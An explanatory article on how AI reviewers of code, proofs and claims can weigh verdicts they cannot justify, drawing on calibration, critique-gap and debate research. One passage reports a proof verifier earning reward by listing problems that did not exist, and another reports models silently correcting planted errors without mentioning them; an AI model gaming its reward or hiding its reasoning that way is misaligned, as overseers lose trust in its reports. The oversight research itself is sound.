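# How an AI reviewer should act when it suspects a verdict is right but cannot justify it

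## What an AI reviewer is asked for: a verdict, a confidence and reasons

An AI reviewer is an AI model that judges a piece of work, such as a change to a computer program, a mathematical proof, a factual claim or another model's answer. Researchers also call these models judges, critics, graders or verifiers. The reviewer reads the work, sometimes runs tests on it, and reports to an overseer, the person or system that acts on the report and is responsible for the outcome. Usually the reviewer can give both its conclusion and the reasons for it. Sometimes, though, it leans towards a conclusion that may well be right but can't give a reason that anyone else could check. How much of a problem this is depends on what the overseer asked for, which varies.

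### Where AI reviewers work

A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually submits the change as a pull request, and someone else reviews and approves it before it joins the main code. AI models now do much of this reviewing. On GitHub, where many software projects keep their code, the company's Copilot reviewer does more than one in five code reviews, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

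The weight given to an AI reviewer's opinion varies, and it grew during 2026. When Anthropic launched a reviewer for Claude Code, it left approval to people (Anthropic, *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*). By October, Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, described a system at Anthropic in which a classifier rates the risk of each change and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot submit approvals that count towards merging, though the setting is off by default.

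Meta has automated more of the process than most. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which filters changes by their origin and a machine-learned risk score, has an AI model read the code, runs further automatic checks and merges what passes. When the paper was written, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. The maintainers of PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library, have since adopted a related system for their own pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

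In mathematics, AI reviewers grade proofs. For the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, the evaluation project MathArena had a jury of three models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, grade other models' solutions on a seven-point scale. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that people then reviewed every solution by hand with the jury's explanations beside them. That caution seems reasonable, given the results of *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 48 solutions in which they had planted errors, and the two human annotators agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with the human grades.

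Fact-checking can be as simple as asking a model whether published statements are true. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, had AI check a few dozen published papers in his own areas of mathematics. It flagged a mistake in five, and he confirmed all five himself. One of the five was his own paper from 2023, and he had wondered for some time whether a subtle calculation in its last section was entirely correct. The model gave him a specific reason for that doubt by pointing to the proof of Theorem 17, where he and his co-authors had misdescribed a set of mathematical objects.

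AI reviewers can also help train other models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to earn more. A reviewer can supply that reward. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and then scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. They used that score as the reward for a second model learning to write proofs. The overseer here is a training program, which uses the score whether or not anyone reads the list of problems.

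A reviewer built for one of these jobs may be badly suited to another. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI's engineers want a reviewer used in training to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises false alarms. For the reviewer they ship to programmers, they accept a few more missed bugs in order to reduce false alarms, because people stop using a tool that raises too many.

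### Verdict, confidence and justification

A verdict is the reviewer's conclusion about the work, which can be an approval, a rejection or a grade. Confidence is the probability the reviewer assigns to its verdict being right. A justification consists of reasons for the verdict that someone else could check.

The AI model inside RADAR accepts or rejects a change, gives a confidence score out of 10, and gives its reasons by sorting the parts of the change into safe signals (reformatting, removal of dead code, new tests) and risk signals (a logic error, a security hole). Automatic acceptance requires a score of at least 8. A reviewer is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, verdicts with a score of 8 are right about four times in five. A reviewer can be confident but badly calibrated, and the score alone would not show this.

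Other overseers use only some of these outputs. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of proof-writing in theoretical computer science, three separately sampled copies of GPT-5.5 vote on each proof. The label depends only on their votes, and two PASS votes are enough for acceptance. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) asks a model twice to choose the better of two answers, swapping their order the second time, and computes its confidence from the probabilities it assigns to the labels "A" and "B". This gives a verdict and a usable confidence without asking for reasons.

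A reviewer can also give reasons without having settled on a verdict. The grading method that Ospanov and colleagues propose prompts a model to defend every possible grade from 0 to 7 for the same proof, and to attach a confidence to each defence. The same model then judges how fair the defended grades are. At least seven of the eight defences argue for a wrong grade. This is fine as a search procedure, but it shows that an overseer learns little from the fact that a reviewer produced a justification, and needs to check the justification to learn more.

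A colleague can check a reason only if it is specific enough. Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation suggests that a team may require a file and line number for any claim about how code behaves, and reject claims inferred from names. A colleague can confirm "Line 212 rejects negative amounts" in seconds, but would have to review the code again to check "The function is called validate_amount, so it presumably validates the amount."

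### Right or wrong, with or without reasons

A verdict is right or wrong, and it comes with checkable reasons or without them. That gives four combinations.

| | With checkable reasons | Without checkable reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | The overseer can confirm the reasons and act | **The hard case:** the reviewer is right, but the overseer has only its word |
| Wrong verdict | The overseer can find the error by checking the reasons | The overseer has only the reviewer's word, and it is wrong |

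Both cells on the right are unsupported verdicts, and neither the reviewer nor the overseer can tell them apart at the time. If the reviewer could, it would have a reason to give. Any rule for what a reviewer should do when it is correct but can't justify its verdict therefore also applies when it is wrong and can't justify it. The rule has to work well on average across both cases, so it matters how often unsupported verdicts turn out to be correct.

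A reason in the left column can be checked, but it may fail the check. Shao and colleagues had this problem with their proof verifier, which they at first rewarded only for predicting the score that human experts had given. On a flawed proof, it could earn full reward by giving the right low score and listing problems that did not exist. They added a second model, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the listed problems were real and whether they justified the score. On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. If a check shows that the reason given for a right verdict is false, the verdict moves back to the right-hand column, and the overseer has lost some time on the check.

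### Approving and rejecting take different kinds of reasons

One demonstrated flaw is enough to justify a rejection. In its launch post, Anthropic describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine, the kind people approve without much scrutiny. The reviewer flagged it as critical because it would have broken the service's authentication, the step that establishes who a user is. The flaw was easy to miss but obvious once pointed out, so the engineer didn't need to trust the reviewer or repeat its work. Trębacz and colleagues make the general point that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while proving a change wrong usually takes a few targeted checks.

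An approval has no such single fact behind it. It usually rests on a search that found nothing, and the value of that search depends on how thorough it was. Shao and colleagues built this difference into their automatic labelling of proofs. They run the verifier many times on each proof. When a run reports problems, several meta-verifier runs vote on whether the problems are real. If enough of the runs that gave the proof its lowest score survive this vote, the proof gets that score. It gets a 1 only if no run found a legitimate problem. They discard the remaining proofs or send them to human experts.

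*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives the asymmetry a mathematical form. It describes a person checking a model's claim through a series of questions. A failed check ends the review with a rejection. A passed check only multiplies a running evidence value by 1/q, where q is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim would have passed that check. The person accepts the claim once the value reaches 1/δ, which keeps the chance of accepting a false claim to at most δ, however the model adapts its answers.

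For example, if δ = 0.01, the evidence starts at 1 and has to reach 100. If a false claim would pass each check half the time (q = 0.5), seven passes are enough, because 2⁷ = 128. If it would pass each check nine times in ten (q = 0.9), the reviewer needs 44 passes. If a check never examines the place where the flaw would be, q is 1 and passing it adds no evidence, however often the reviewer repeats it.

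This is only a tendency, because some approvals rest on a positive argument that covers every case. If a change only reformats a program, for example, a reviewer can show that the program's behaviour stays the same, and several of the safe signals in RADAR are of this sort. Meta skips the AI review for some changes generated by a fixed, fully specified procedure, because engineers have already vetted the procedure. Such arguments are harder to find for changes that alter what a program does, so the reviewer mostly relies on its search.

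When a search finds no problems, a careful reviewer therefore reports that result rather than calling the work correct. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger gives results from AI searches for counterexamples in papers on the preprint server arXiv. He uses the label "no counterexample found", not "correct", for about 61% of 137 papers from August and September 2026, compared with 36% of 656 earlier papers. According to Anthropic's documentation, its tool likewise responds to a clean review by reporting that it detected no issues, and it neither approves nor blocks the change.

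Overseers often get less than a verdict, a confidence and reasons. By GitHub's count, Copilot made no comment in 29% of its reviews, and a reader has to decide what the lack of comments means. Trębacz and colleagues warn against taking a clean review as a guarantee. Human reviewers often leave no comments either. *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, by the software company Vercel, reports that human reviewers had approved over half of the pull requests in its largest codebase without commenting. Approving without giving reasons was normal well before AI reviewers did it, so an AI reviewer that approves on a hunch won't stand out.

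"I cannot justify it" means different things for a rejection and an approval. A reviewer that wants to reject but can't justify it suspects a flaw it has not found, and is missing a specific fact that would settle the matter. If it wants to approve but can't justify it, there is some part of the work that it did not cover or could not follow. It can often name that part, even though it can't say what the part contains.

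### A change to a payment program

Suppose a reviewer receives a change to a program that charges customers' cards. When the bank's server does not answer in time, the new version waits and tries the charge again. The reviewer checks the ordinary path and the paths where the second attempt succeeds or fails for good. These all look right, and the tests pass. The remaining branch runs when the bank's first answer arrives late, after the second attempt has begun. It passes the payment to another routine through several layers of configuration, and the reviewer can't work out which routine that is. The change is sound if that routine cancels the duplicate charge, but otherwise some customers will pay twice.

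The reviewer still thinks the change is probably sound. If p is the probability that it is, the reviewer's confidence is p in "approve" and 1 − p in "reject". It puts p well above one half, so it favors approval, but it lacks a justification. The passed tests don't supply one, because none of them enters the branch in question, so each has a q of 1 for a flaw there.

Money makes the case less forgiving. Meta keeps code that falls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law on companies' financial reporting, out of RADAR's automatic review of changes that people write, and a payment program might well fall under such an exclusion. Where it doesn't, the reviewer has several options:

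- It can keep looking, for instance by reading the configuration files or writing a test that forces the late answer.
- It can approve. If the branch does charge customers twice, this is a false acceptance, the approval of flawed work.
- It can reject. If the change is sound, this is a false rejection, and the programmer will reasonably ask for a flaw that the reviewer cannot name.
- It can abstain, which means declining to give a verdict. Badshah and colleagues have their judge do this whenever its uncertainty exceeds a set threshold, and they call the share of cases on which it does answer its coverage. Their rule looks only at uncertainty, so a judge with high confidence and no reasons would still answer.
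- It can refer the case to a stronger model or a person, ideally with a note about which branch it could not trace.
- It can report that it leans towards approval and mark the leaning as unsupported. The nearest thing in current products is probably the approval assessment in each Copilot review. GitHub shows the overseer whether Copilot considers the change ready, but the assessment does not count towards merging unless an administrator has also switched approvals on.

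## How a reviewer can be right without being able to say why

The reviewer of the payment change thinks the change is sound, although it can't trace the one branch that matters. Its opinion may still be more than a guess. People can recognise a face, or hear that a sentence is ungrammatical, without being able to list the cues they used. Language models can also sometimes tell that a piece of work is flawed without being able to point to the flaw. The critique gap is the amount by which a model's ability to tell that work is flawed exceeds its ability to point to the flaw.

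### Measuring the critique gap

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt at OpenAI to measure the gap. The researchers trained language models on several tasks, including generating, discriminating and critiquing. In generating, the model reads a text and writes a short summary of one aspect of it. In discriminating, it gives a probability that a summary has a flaw. In critiquing, it describes a flaw in words. In one example, a summary of a story about a king places it in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that the story is set in a video game. Because the same model learned all the tasks, a gap between them can't come from one model knowing more than another.

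These abilities have no common unit, so Saunders and colleagues used discriminating and critiquing separately to choose between two summaries the model had written of the same text. The discriminator chooses the summary with the lower probability of a flaw. For critiquing, the model writes a critique of each summary, a person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and those judgments determine which summary is chosen. People then compare the chosen summary with the model's ordinary output, which by definition scores 50% against itself. A perfect chooser would score 75%, because half the time the better summary is the one the model would have produced anyway, which counts as half a win, and the other half it wins outright (½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾). The critique gap is the discriminator's score minus the critic's.

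The gap was positive for summaries and stayed roughly constant as models grew. The team also used artificial tasks in which a program could check every answer and critique. One was 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. A critique names a clause that fails, and the gap was positive. The gap was negative for adding six-digit numbers, where a critique names a wrong digit, and for RACE, a reading test where a critique names a wrongly answered question. The gap may have narrowed with model size on most of the artificial tasks, but the trend was the opposite on RACE. Overall, there was no clear sign that critiquing was catching up as models grew.

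The gap can be negative, even though a model can hardly describe a flaw it doesn't recognise, because a person or program checks the critiques. The model can propose a flaw it has little confidence in and let the checker decide, while the discriminator gets no such help. This raises the critic's score, so the true gap may be wider than the measured one.

Another weakness is that people judged which summaries were good, and they missed many flaws. When writers planted a flaw in a summary, other people found it 27% of the time unaided and 45% of the time with the model's critiques. Part of the gap may also depend on how many critiques people saw. Those who saw eight critiques of each summary chose better than those who saw one, though still not as well as the discriminator. The method also can't distinguish a reason the model failed to give from one it could never have put into words. Saunders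 and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest it may be a core difficulty in aligning AI.

### Later evidence

Those models are several generations old, and later studies examine the gap in other ways. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, built a benchmark in which a model analyses an answer and then judges it, but only the judgment is scored. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, checked what this kind of scoring misses by having people rate the quality of critiques on a later benchmark that scores the same way.

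| | Right verdict | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality critique | 55.3% | 14.6% |
| Low-quality critique | 26.0% | 4.1% |

Almost a third of the right verdicts came with a poor critique. The verdict was right in 86% of the cases with a low-quality critique (26.0 out of 30.1) and in 79% of those with a high-quality one (55.3 out of 69.9). The direction of that difference may be an accident of the sample, but the figures are evidence against the assumption that a reviewer with bad reasons probably has a bad verdict.

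Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can apparently hold information about an error that never appears in those steps. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted a slip such as 3 + 4 = 6 in a model's reasoning about a school maths problem and let the model continue. In 55% to 78% of cases, three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family carried the slip through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning, then gave the right final answer without mentioning the slip. They corrected it openly in fewer than 6% of cases. The silent recoveries also left a pattern in the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Strengthening that pattern made the models better at finding mistakes, and weakening it made them worse.

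The effect almost disappears when the mistakes are the model's own. On the original problems, the smallest R1 model reached a wrong conclusion in its reasoning 17.5% of the time and recovered in only about one in nine of those cases. The other models did no better. That makes sense, because a model would normally avoid the planted mistakes but makes its own where it knows least. A reviewer can therefore expect more from its unspoken sense of error when it reads simple work by someone else than when it checks its own.

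### Style and memory

An unsupported verdict can rest on a statistical cue that has little to do with the content of the work. Saunders and colleagues suggest that their discriminator could have identified a summary's writer from the style, and learned that some writers make more mistakes. It would then predict quite well which summaries had flaws, without detecting the flaws themselves. The payment change might likewise have the tidy comments and thorough tests of a programmer whose code usually works. These are real evidence about the programmer, but only indirect evidence about the change, and anyone can imitate them.

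A reviewer that knows which cue it used can report that cue, and the overseer can check it. Meta's RADAR, for example, explicitly takes a change's origin into account. The verdict stays unsupported only if the reviewer responds to a cue it cannot name.

Memory is another possible source. A reviewer may have seen many payment programs in training, most of which cancelled duplicate charges, and be unable to cite one. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for traces of this kind of knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations as it read the question or those of a different model reading the same question. If the model has private knowledge of whether it will be right, its own activations should give the better prediction.

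Across all questions, a model's own activations were little or no better than another model's at predicting whether its answers were right. But models of similar size tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, so one model's activations can stand in for another's. On questions that only one of the two models got right, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematics. The factual advantage grew through the model's layers, which fits the idea that the model was retrieving something from memory. An AI reviewer's feeling that a factual claim is right may therefore contain a little information that no outsider has, but a similar feeling about a proof probably contains nothing that a second model couldn't supply.

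### Arguments too long to trace

A reviewer may also have a good argument for its verdict that is too long for anyone to check. Researchers know this problem best from debate, a proposed way of supervising AI in which two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate with a pull request. One model writes the code, and the other claims that a function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step, the second disputes one step that calls a library, and eventually they disagree about which version of the library is in use. The judge can settle that quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

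This works only if the honest side can find the step to attack. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics questions. The dishonest debater could often build a large argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was wrong, but neither knew which step contained the error. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem.

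Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so it must have smaller prime factors, but nobody has published them. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false. To say which, the honest debater would have to know something about where the factors lie. If it could do this every time the dishonest debater split a range in two, it could find the factors. Since it can't find them, it can say only that there is a mistake somewhere.

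An honest reviewer has no trouble here, because the quick test is a reason that others can check. Cases where the reviewer's knowledge comes from experience are harder. Barnes and Christiano argue that experts can justifiably be 90% confident far more often than they can write out an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. The expert relies on concepts that summarize a lot of practice, and trusts them because they have worked before. The argument becomes enormously long if the expert has to write it without those concepts.

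Long arguments are also fragile. In the physics debates, the honest arguments had around 30 steps with less than half written out. If an argument needs 60 steps and a judge is independently 99% sure of each, the judge should be only about 55% sure of the conclusion (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). An opponent who says "there is an error in there somewhere" then sounds reasonable, whether or not there is one. The judge can spot-check a few steps, but those will nearly always be correct in a dishonest argument too.

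Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol that deals with this by no longer requiring the critic to locate the error. One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover earns points only by picking out a probability that is wrong and saying whether it is too high or too low. Suppose that one of ten claims is false and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% probability of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover gains very little. The estimator can thus resist a bad argument by spreading its doubt across the claims, without identifying the false one.

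Honest provers pay for this, because the estimator can also spread doubt over a correct argument. The protocol guarantees that an honest prover can win only if its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. In one of their examples, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, which gives ρ = 4. A chain of 40 steps that must all hold has ρ = 40, so a doubt of 2.5% about each step could be enough to sink it. (The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. The version of July 2026 corrects this.)

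Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol will reject some correct arguments to avoid accepting false ones, since it can't tell fragile true arguments from fragile false ones. A reviewer using it might therefore reject the payment change even if the change were safe. Approving the change requires every path through the code to be safe, so a single path that charges twice would make the approval wrong.

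### Whether the reviewer knows what moved it

An overseer would treat a verdict based on the author's style differently from one based on years of experience with payment code. Asking the reviewer which it was may not help, because people are unreliable at answering such questions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, yet none mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

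Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people often don't observe the causes of their choices and instead explain them with a plausible theory of why someone would choose that way. As evidence, they pointed out that people who only hear a situation described tend to give the same explanations as the people in it.

Language models show a similar result. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how twelve models behaved in nine evaluations, such as how often a model gives up a correct answer when a user objects. They then asked each model to predict its own behaviour. Predictions based on a description of the situation barely correlated with what the model did (0.04). Showing the model the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But when they asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead, the answers predicted the model's behaviour about as well (0.28).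 The models seemed to be describing AI systems in general, somewhat more favourably when the question was about themselves.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found evidence on the other side in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They had 18 models make a decision, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain it. Other models then predicted what each model would decide in a slightly different case. Seeing the explanation removed 11% to 37% of the predictors' errors. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from another model that had reached the same decision, even when the other model was stronger. Still, 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the new case wrong.

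The two results are compatible because the models were explaining different things. Mayne and colleagues asked about a single decision whose facts the models could see, while Blandfort and Pawar asked about general tendencies. A reviewer's account of why it distrusts a particular branch may therefore be worth reading, but its account of whether it tends to approve too easily is much less useful.

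Whether models have any special access to their own workings is disputed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models trained to explain internal processes explained their own best. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports no such advantage in a similar test on behaviour, in which two small models learned to predict themselves and each other. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a middle position, that a model predicts itself well without needing to observe its own thinking, because the predictor and the model being predicted have the same learned concepts.

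For an overseer, the size of the effect matters more than its explanation. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B was better than Llama3-70B at predicting whether Llama3-70B's answers were right, apparently because Qwen had more knowledge of the subject. An overseer deciding how far to trust a reviewer will usually learn more from a stronger model, or from the reviewer's past results, than from the reviewer's self-assessment.

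### Is a good record enough?

Philosophers disagree about whether a reviewer's unexplained verdict is justified just because its earlier ones were nearly always right. Reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. An overseer who accepts a proof because two of three models voted for it is trusting the models the way people trust their eyesight and memory.

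The opposing view, which we can call the accountability view, is that a verdict others will act on needs reasons they can check. The overseer answers for the outcome, and the programmer can't fix a change if told only that it was rejected. Checkable reasons also let people catch a reviewer that has started to go wrong before the damage shows up in its record. Saunders and colleagues raise a related worry about training AI systems only on outcomes. Outcomes can be slow or expensive to observe, which tempts people to use a substitute, and people have little insight into how the resulting system will behave on new kinds of cases.

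The philosopher Laurence BonJour raised an objection to reliabilism in 1980. He imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it or that such a power is possible. One day Norman comes to believe through clairvoyance that the president is in New York. The belief is true and comes from a reliable process, yet it seems irrational for Norman to hold it. A reviewer whose reliability nobody has measured is in Norman's position, and so is the overseer who relies on it. Measuring the reviewer's reliability answers the objection, but it does so by giving the overseer a checkable reason to trust the reviewer. That reason gives no information about the code.

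A track record also has to cover the relevant kind of verdict. Suppose that a reviewer is right about 95% of all changes, 99% of changes that only reformat code, and 70% of changes to payment retries. Reliabilism doesn't specify which figure applies to the change at hand, which epistemologists call the generality problem. To judge an unsupported verdict, the overseer needs the reviewer's success rate on other unsupported verdicts about similar work. An overall rate mixes these with easy cases. It also hides hesitation, because a reviewer that notices conflicting evidence may still pick a side. The rate must also beat that of a reviewer that approves everything, which would be right 90% of the time if 90% of submitted changes were sound.

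The most serious problem with the accountability view is that reasons may not help the people who read them. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged whether a model's answers to competition maths problems were right. The students were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. With about 150 judgments in each condition, the drop could easily be chance, but there's no sign of a benefit.

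Zhu and colleagues then compared seven models, using AI raters in place of people. Their measure gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a rater can't score well by accepting everything. The most accurate models tended to have some of the least useful justifications, mainly because they justified their wrong answers so convincingly. Requiring reasons can make a reviewer more persuasive without making its errors easier to find. In an example from *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a weak reviewer restated the work's own reasoning in polished language and declared it correct.

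Adopting the accountability view would also mean discarding a lot of knowledge. If Barnes and Christiano are right about experts, many verdicts without a checkable argument deserve 90% confidence, and we would have to ignore them all. Every justification also relies on something taken on trust. A colleague who confirms what line 212 does still trusts the programming language and the documentation, mostly because they have been reliable so far.

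The accountability view seems right about what an overseer may demand, and reliabilism seems right about what counts as evidence. An unexplained verdict deserves as much weight as the reviewer's measured accuracy on similar unexplained verdicts supports. Without such measurements, it deserves very little weight, however confident the reviewer is. But a reason can tell the programmer what to fix, and even a good record can't.

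### When intuition can be trusted

Often the overseer has no record to consult and has to judge whether the reviewer could have learned to be right. Psychologists have faced the same question about human experts. Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions under pressure without comparing options, while Daniel Kahneman had documented errors of judgment. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein tried to work out where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. Both regarded skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has learned.

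For this to work, the environment must be regular enough to contain cues that predict the outcome, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or make long-range political forecasts don't, because the outcomes are too unpredictable for anyone to learn reliable cues. Kahneman and Klein add that strong confidence doesn't show that the conditions hold, since people also feel it when they don't. Skill at one part of a job also doesn't carry over to the rest, so an auditor may be good at judging accounts but poor at noticing fraud.

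An AI reviewer meets these conditions better in some parts of its job than in others. Code is a regular environment, and training can supply many examples with clear feedback, such as whether a program passes its tests, so a reviewer's sense that an ordinary function is wrong may well deserve some trust. The late-answer branch in the payment change meets the conditions less well. Tests rarely make a bank's answer arrive late, a double charge may surface only weeks later in a customer's complaint, and that complaint is unlikely to reach the reviewer's training. The deciding fact is also in this program's configuration, which the reviewer can't learn from experience with other programs. Its leaning here is probably little more informative than the general rate at which such changes turn out to be sound.

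Even when a reviewer can't explain an intuition that meets the conditions, someone may be able to recover the reasons behind it. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care units who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers then went through particular cases with them in detail and listed the signs they had been responding to. Some of those signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

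## Looking for the missing reason before reporting

When a reviewer can't say why it leans towards a verdict, it can look in the work itself for any true reason that the overseer can check, even if that reason didn't cause the leaning. If it finds one, it should judge the work again on that basis, without pretending that it had this reason all along. If it finds nothing, it should still adjust its confidence, because a failed search is also evidence.

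A sensible order is to write down what would make the verdict wrong, run the code, look for an input that breaks it, look up missing facts, use a formal checker if there is one, and ask for a second review. The order can change with the case. The mathematician David Blackwell studied a searcher who must find an object in one of several boxes, where each look costs something and may miss. The cheapest plan on average is always to look next in the box with the highest value of

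(probability that the object is there × chance that a look would find it) ÷ cost of a look.

For a reviewer, the boxes are the parts of the work where a flaw could be. Each time the reviewer checks a part and finds nothing, a flaw there becomes less likely, until another part is the better one to check. By this rule, the reviewer should run a quick test of the branch it couldn't follow well before it rereads the ordinary path.

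### What would make the verdict wrong

The reviewer of the payment change leans towards approval, so it should first describe how approval could be a mistake. For example, the customer could be charged twice if the bank responds late. The reviewer can then simulate a late response and check for a second charge. "There may be a timing problem" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify what to simulate or check for.

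### Running the code and looking for a counterexample

A judge that only reads the work has to infer what running it would show. *OpenComputer* (2026) compares two ways of grading AI agents' attempts at 120 desktop software tasks. A program that inspected the application's final state matched human verdicts on 113 tasks, while an AI judge that read the agent's steps and screenshots matched them on 95. Some of the agents' mistakes were tiny on screen, such as two entries typed into one spreadsheet cell. For code, Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run the code.

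AI reviewers often don't run the code they are judging, even when they can. In *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests judges on AI-written simulators, a judge based on Claude Haiku ran the program in only 41.8% of cases, and one based on Claude Sonnet did so in 11 of 50. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) let OpenAI's Codex agent run code while reviewing 300 short programs. Codex ran commands in 171 of the reviews, but in 168 of those it first replaced the program with its own corrected version and ran only that. That can show that the correction works, but it doesn't test the complaint about the original.

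The choice of test also matters. Farrag also gave six models each program's output on the examples printed in its requirement. This lowered false rejections by 1.5 percentage points and false acceptances by 0.5. The effect was probably small because printed examples tend to be ordinary inputs, and hidden flaws tend to show up on other inputs.

A counterexample, a permitted input on which the work fails, is much stronger evidence. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge competition programs and to supply a counterexample for any they rejected. A judge program then checked that the input was permitted and made the submission fail. A model with 35 billion parameters found valid counterexamples for 16.1% of the flawed programs without tools, 40.6% when it could run code, and 62.7% after training for the task. GPT-5.5 found them for 81.5% without tools.

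Three competitive programmers checked 400 of the trained model's diagnoses. Among programs that compiled, the model's counterexample worked for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the wrong or empty ones. A reviewer should therefore trust a suspicion less if it can't find a working counterexample, though more than a quarter of the correct diagnoses also lacked one.

Looking for a counterexample can also build a case for approval. In one example, the model compared a program with a slow but simple version on 100,000 random inputs and found no mismatch. It then calculated the program's worst-case workload, timed the program on a large input and checked the boundary cases. An overseer can repeat all these steps.

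The payment reviewer could do something similar by simulating a bank that responds late and counting the charges after each run. If the simulation uses the live configuration, this may settle the question. But test environments often have their own configuration, and a clean run is then weaker evidence.

### Running the reviewer's own fix

A reviewer that suspects a flaw can often write a fix more easily than it can prove the flaw exists. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) uses the fix to test the complaint. LLM reviewers judged short Python programs against written requirements and, when they rejected one, explained why and proposed a correction. Asking for the explanation and correction itself increased false rejections. A filter then ran the original program and the correction on the benchmark's tests and on further inputs that GPT-4o generated from the requirement.

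| Original program | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Changes the verdict to acceptance, since the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Changes the verdict to acceptance, since the fix does harm |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Asks for up to two new judgments based on the failed tests, and keeps the rejection if they don't resolve it |

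The filter cut the average false rejection rate across five models from 54.8% to 16.3% on one benchmark, from 69.0% to 28.9% on a second and from 51.0% to 24.0% on a third. False acceptances rose slightly in many cases, for example from 0% to 1.8% for GPT-4o on the first benchmark. Jin and Chen warn that the filter's effectiveness is limited by the strength of its tests.

That warning applied to their own study, where Farrag found that the released tests for the second benchmark were never called, so every program that loaded passed them, including 252 buggy ones. He repaired the tests and repeated the experiment with six newer models, which rejected far fewer correct programs before filtering. The filter reversed 62 of 195 false rejections, lowering their rate from 12.5% to 8.6%, while false acceptances rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. The gain is useful but much smaller than the original one.

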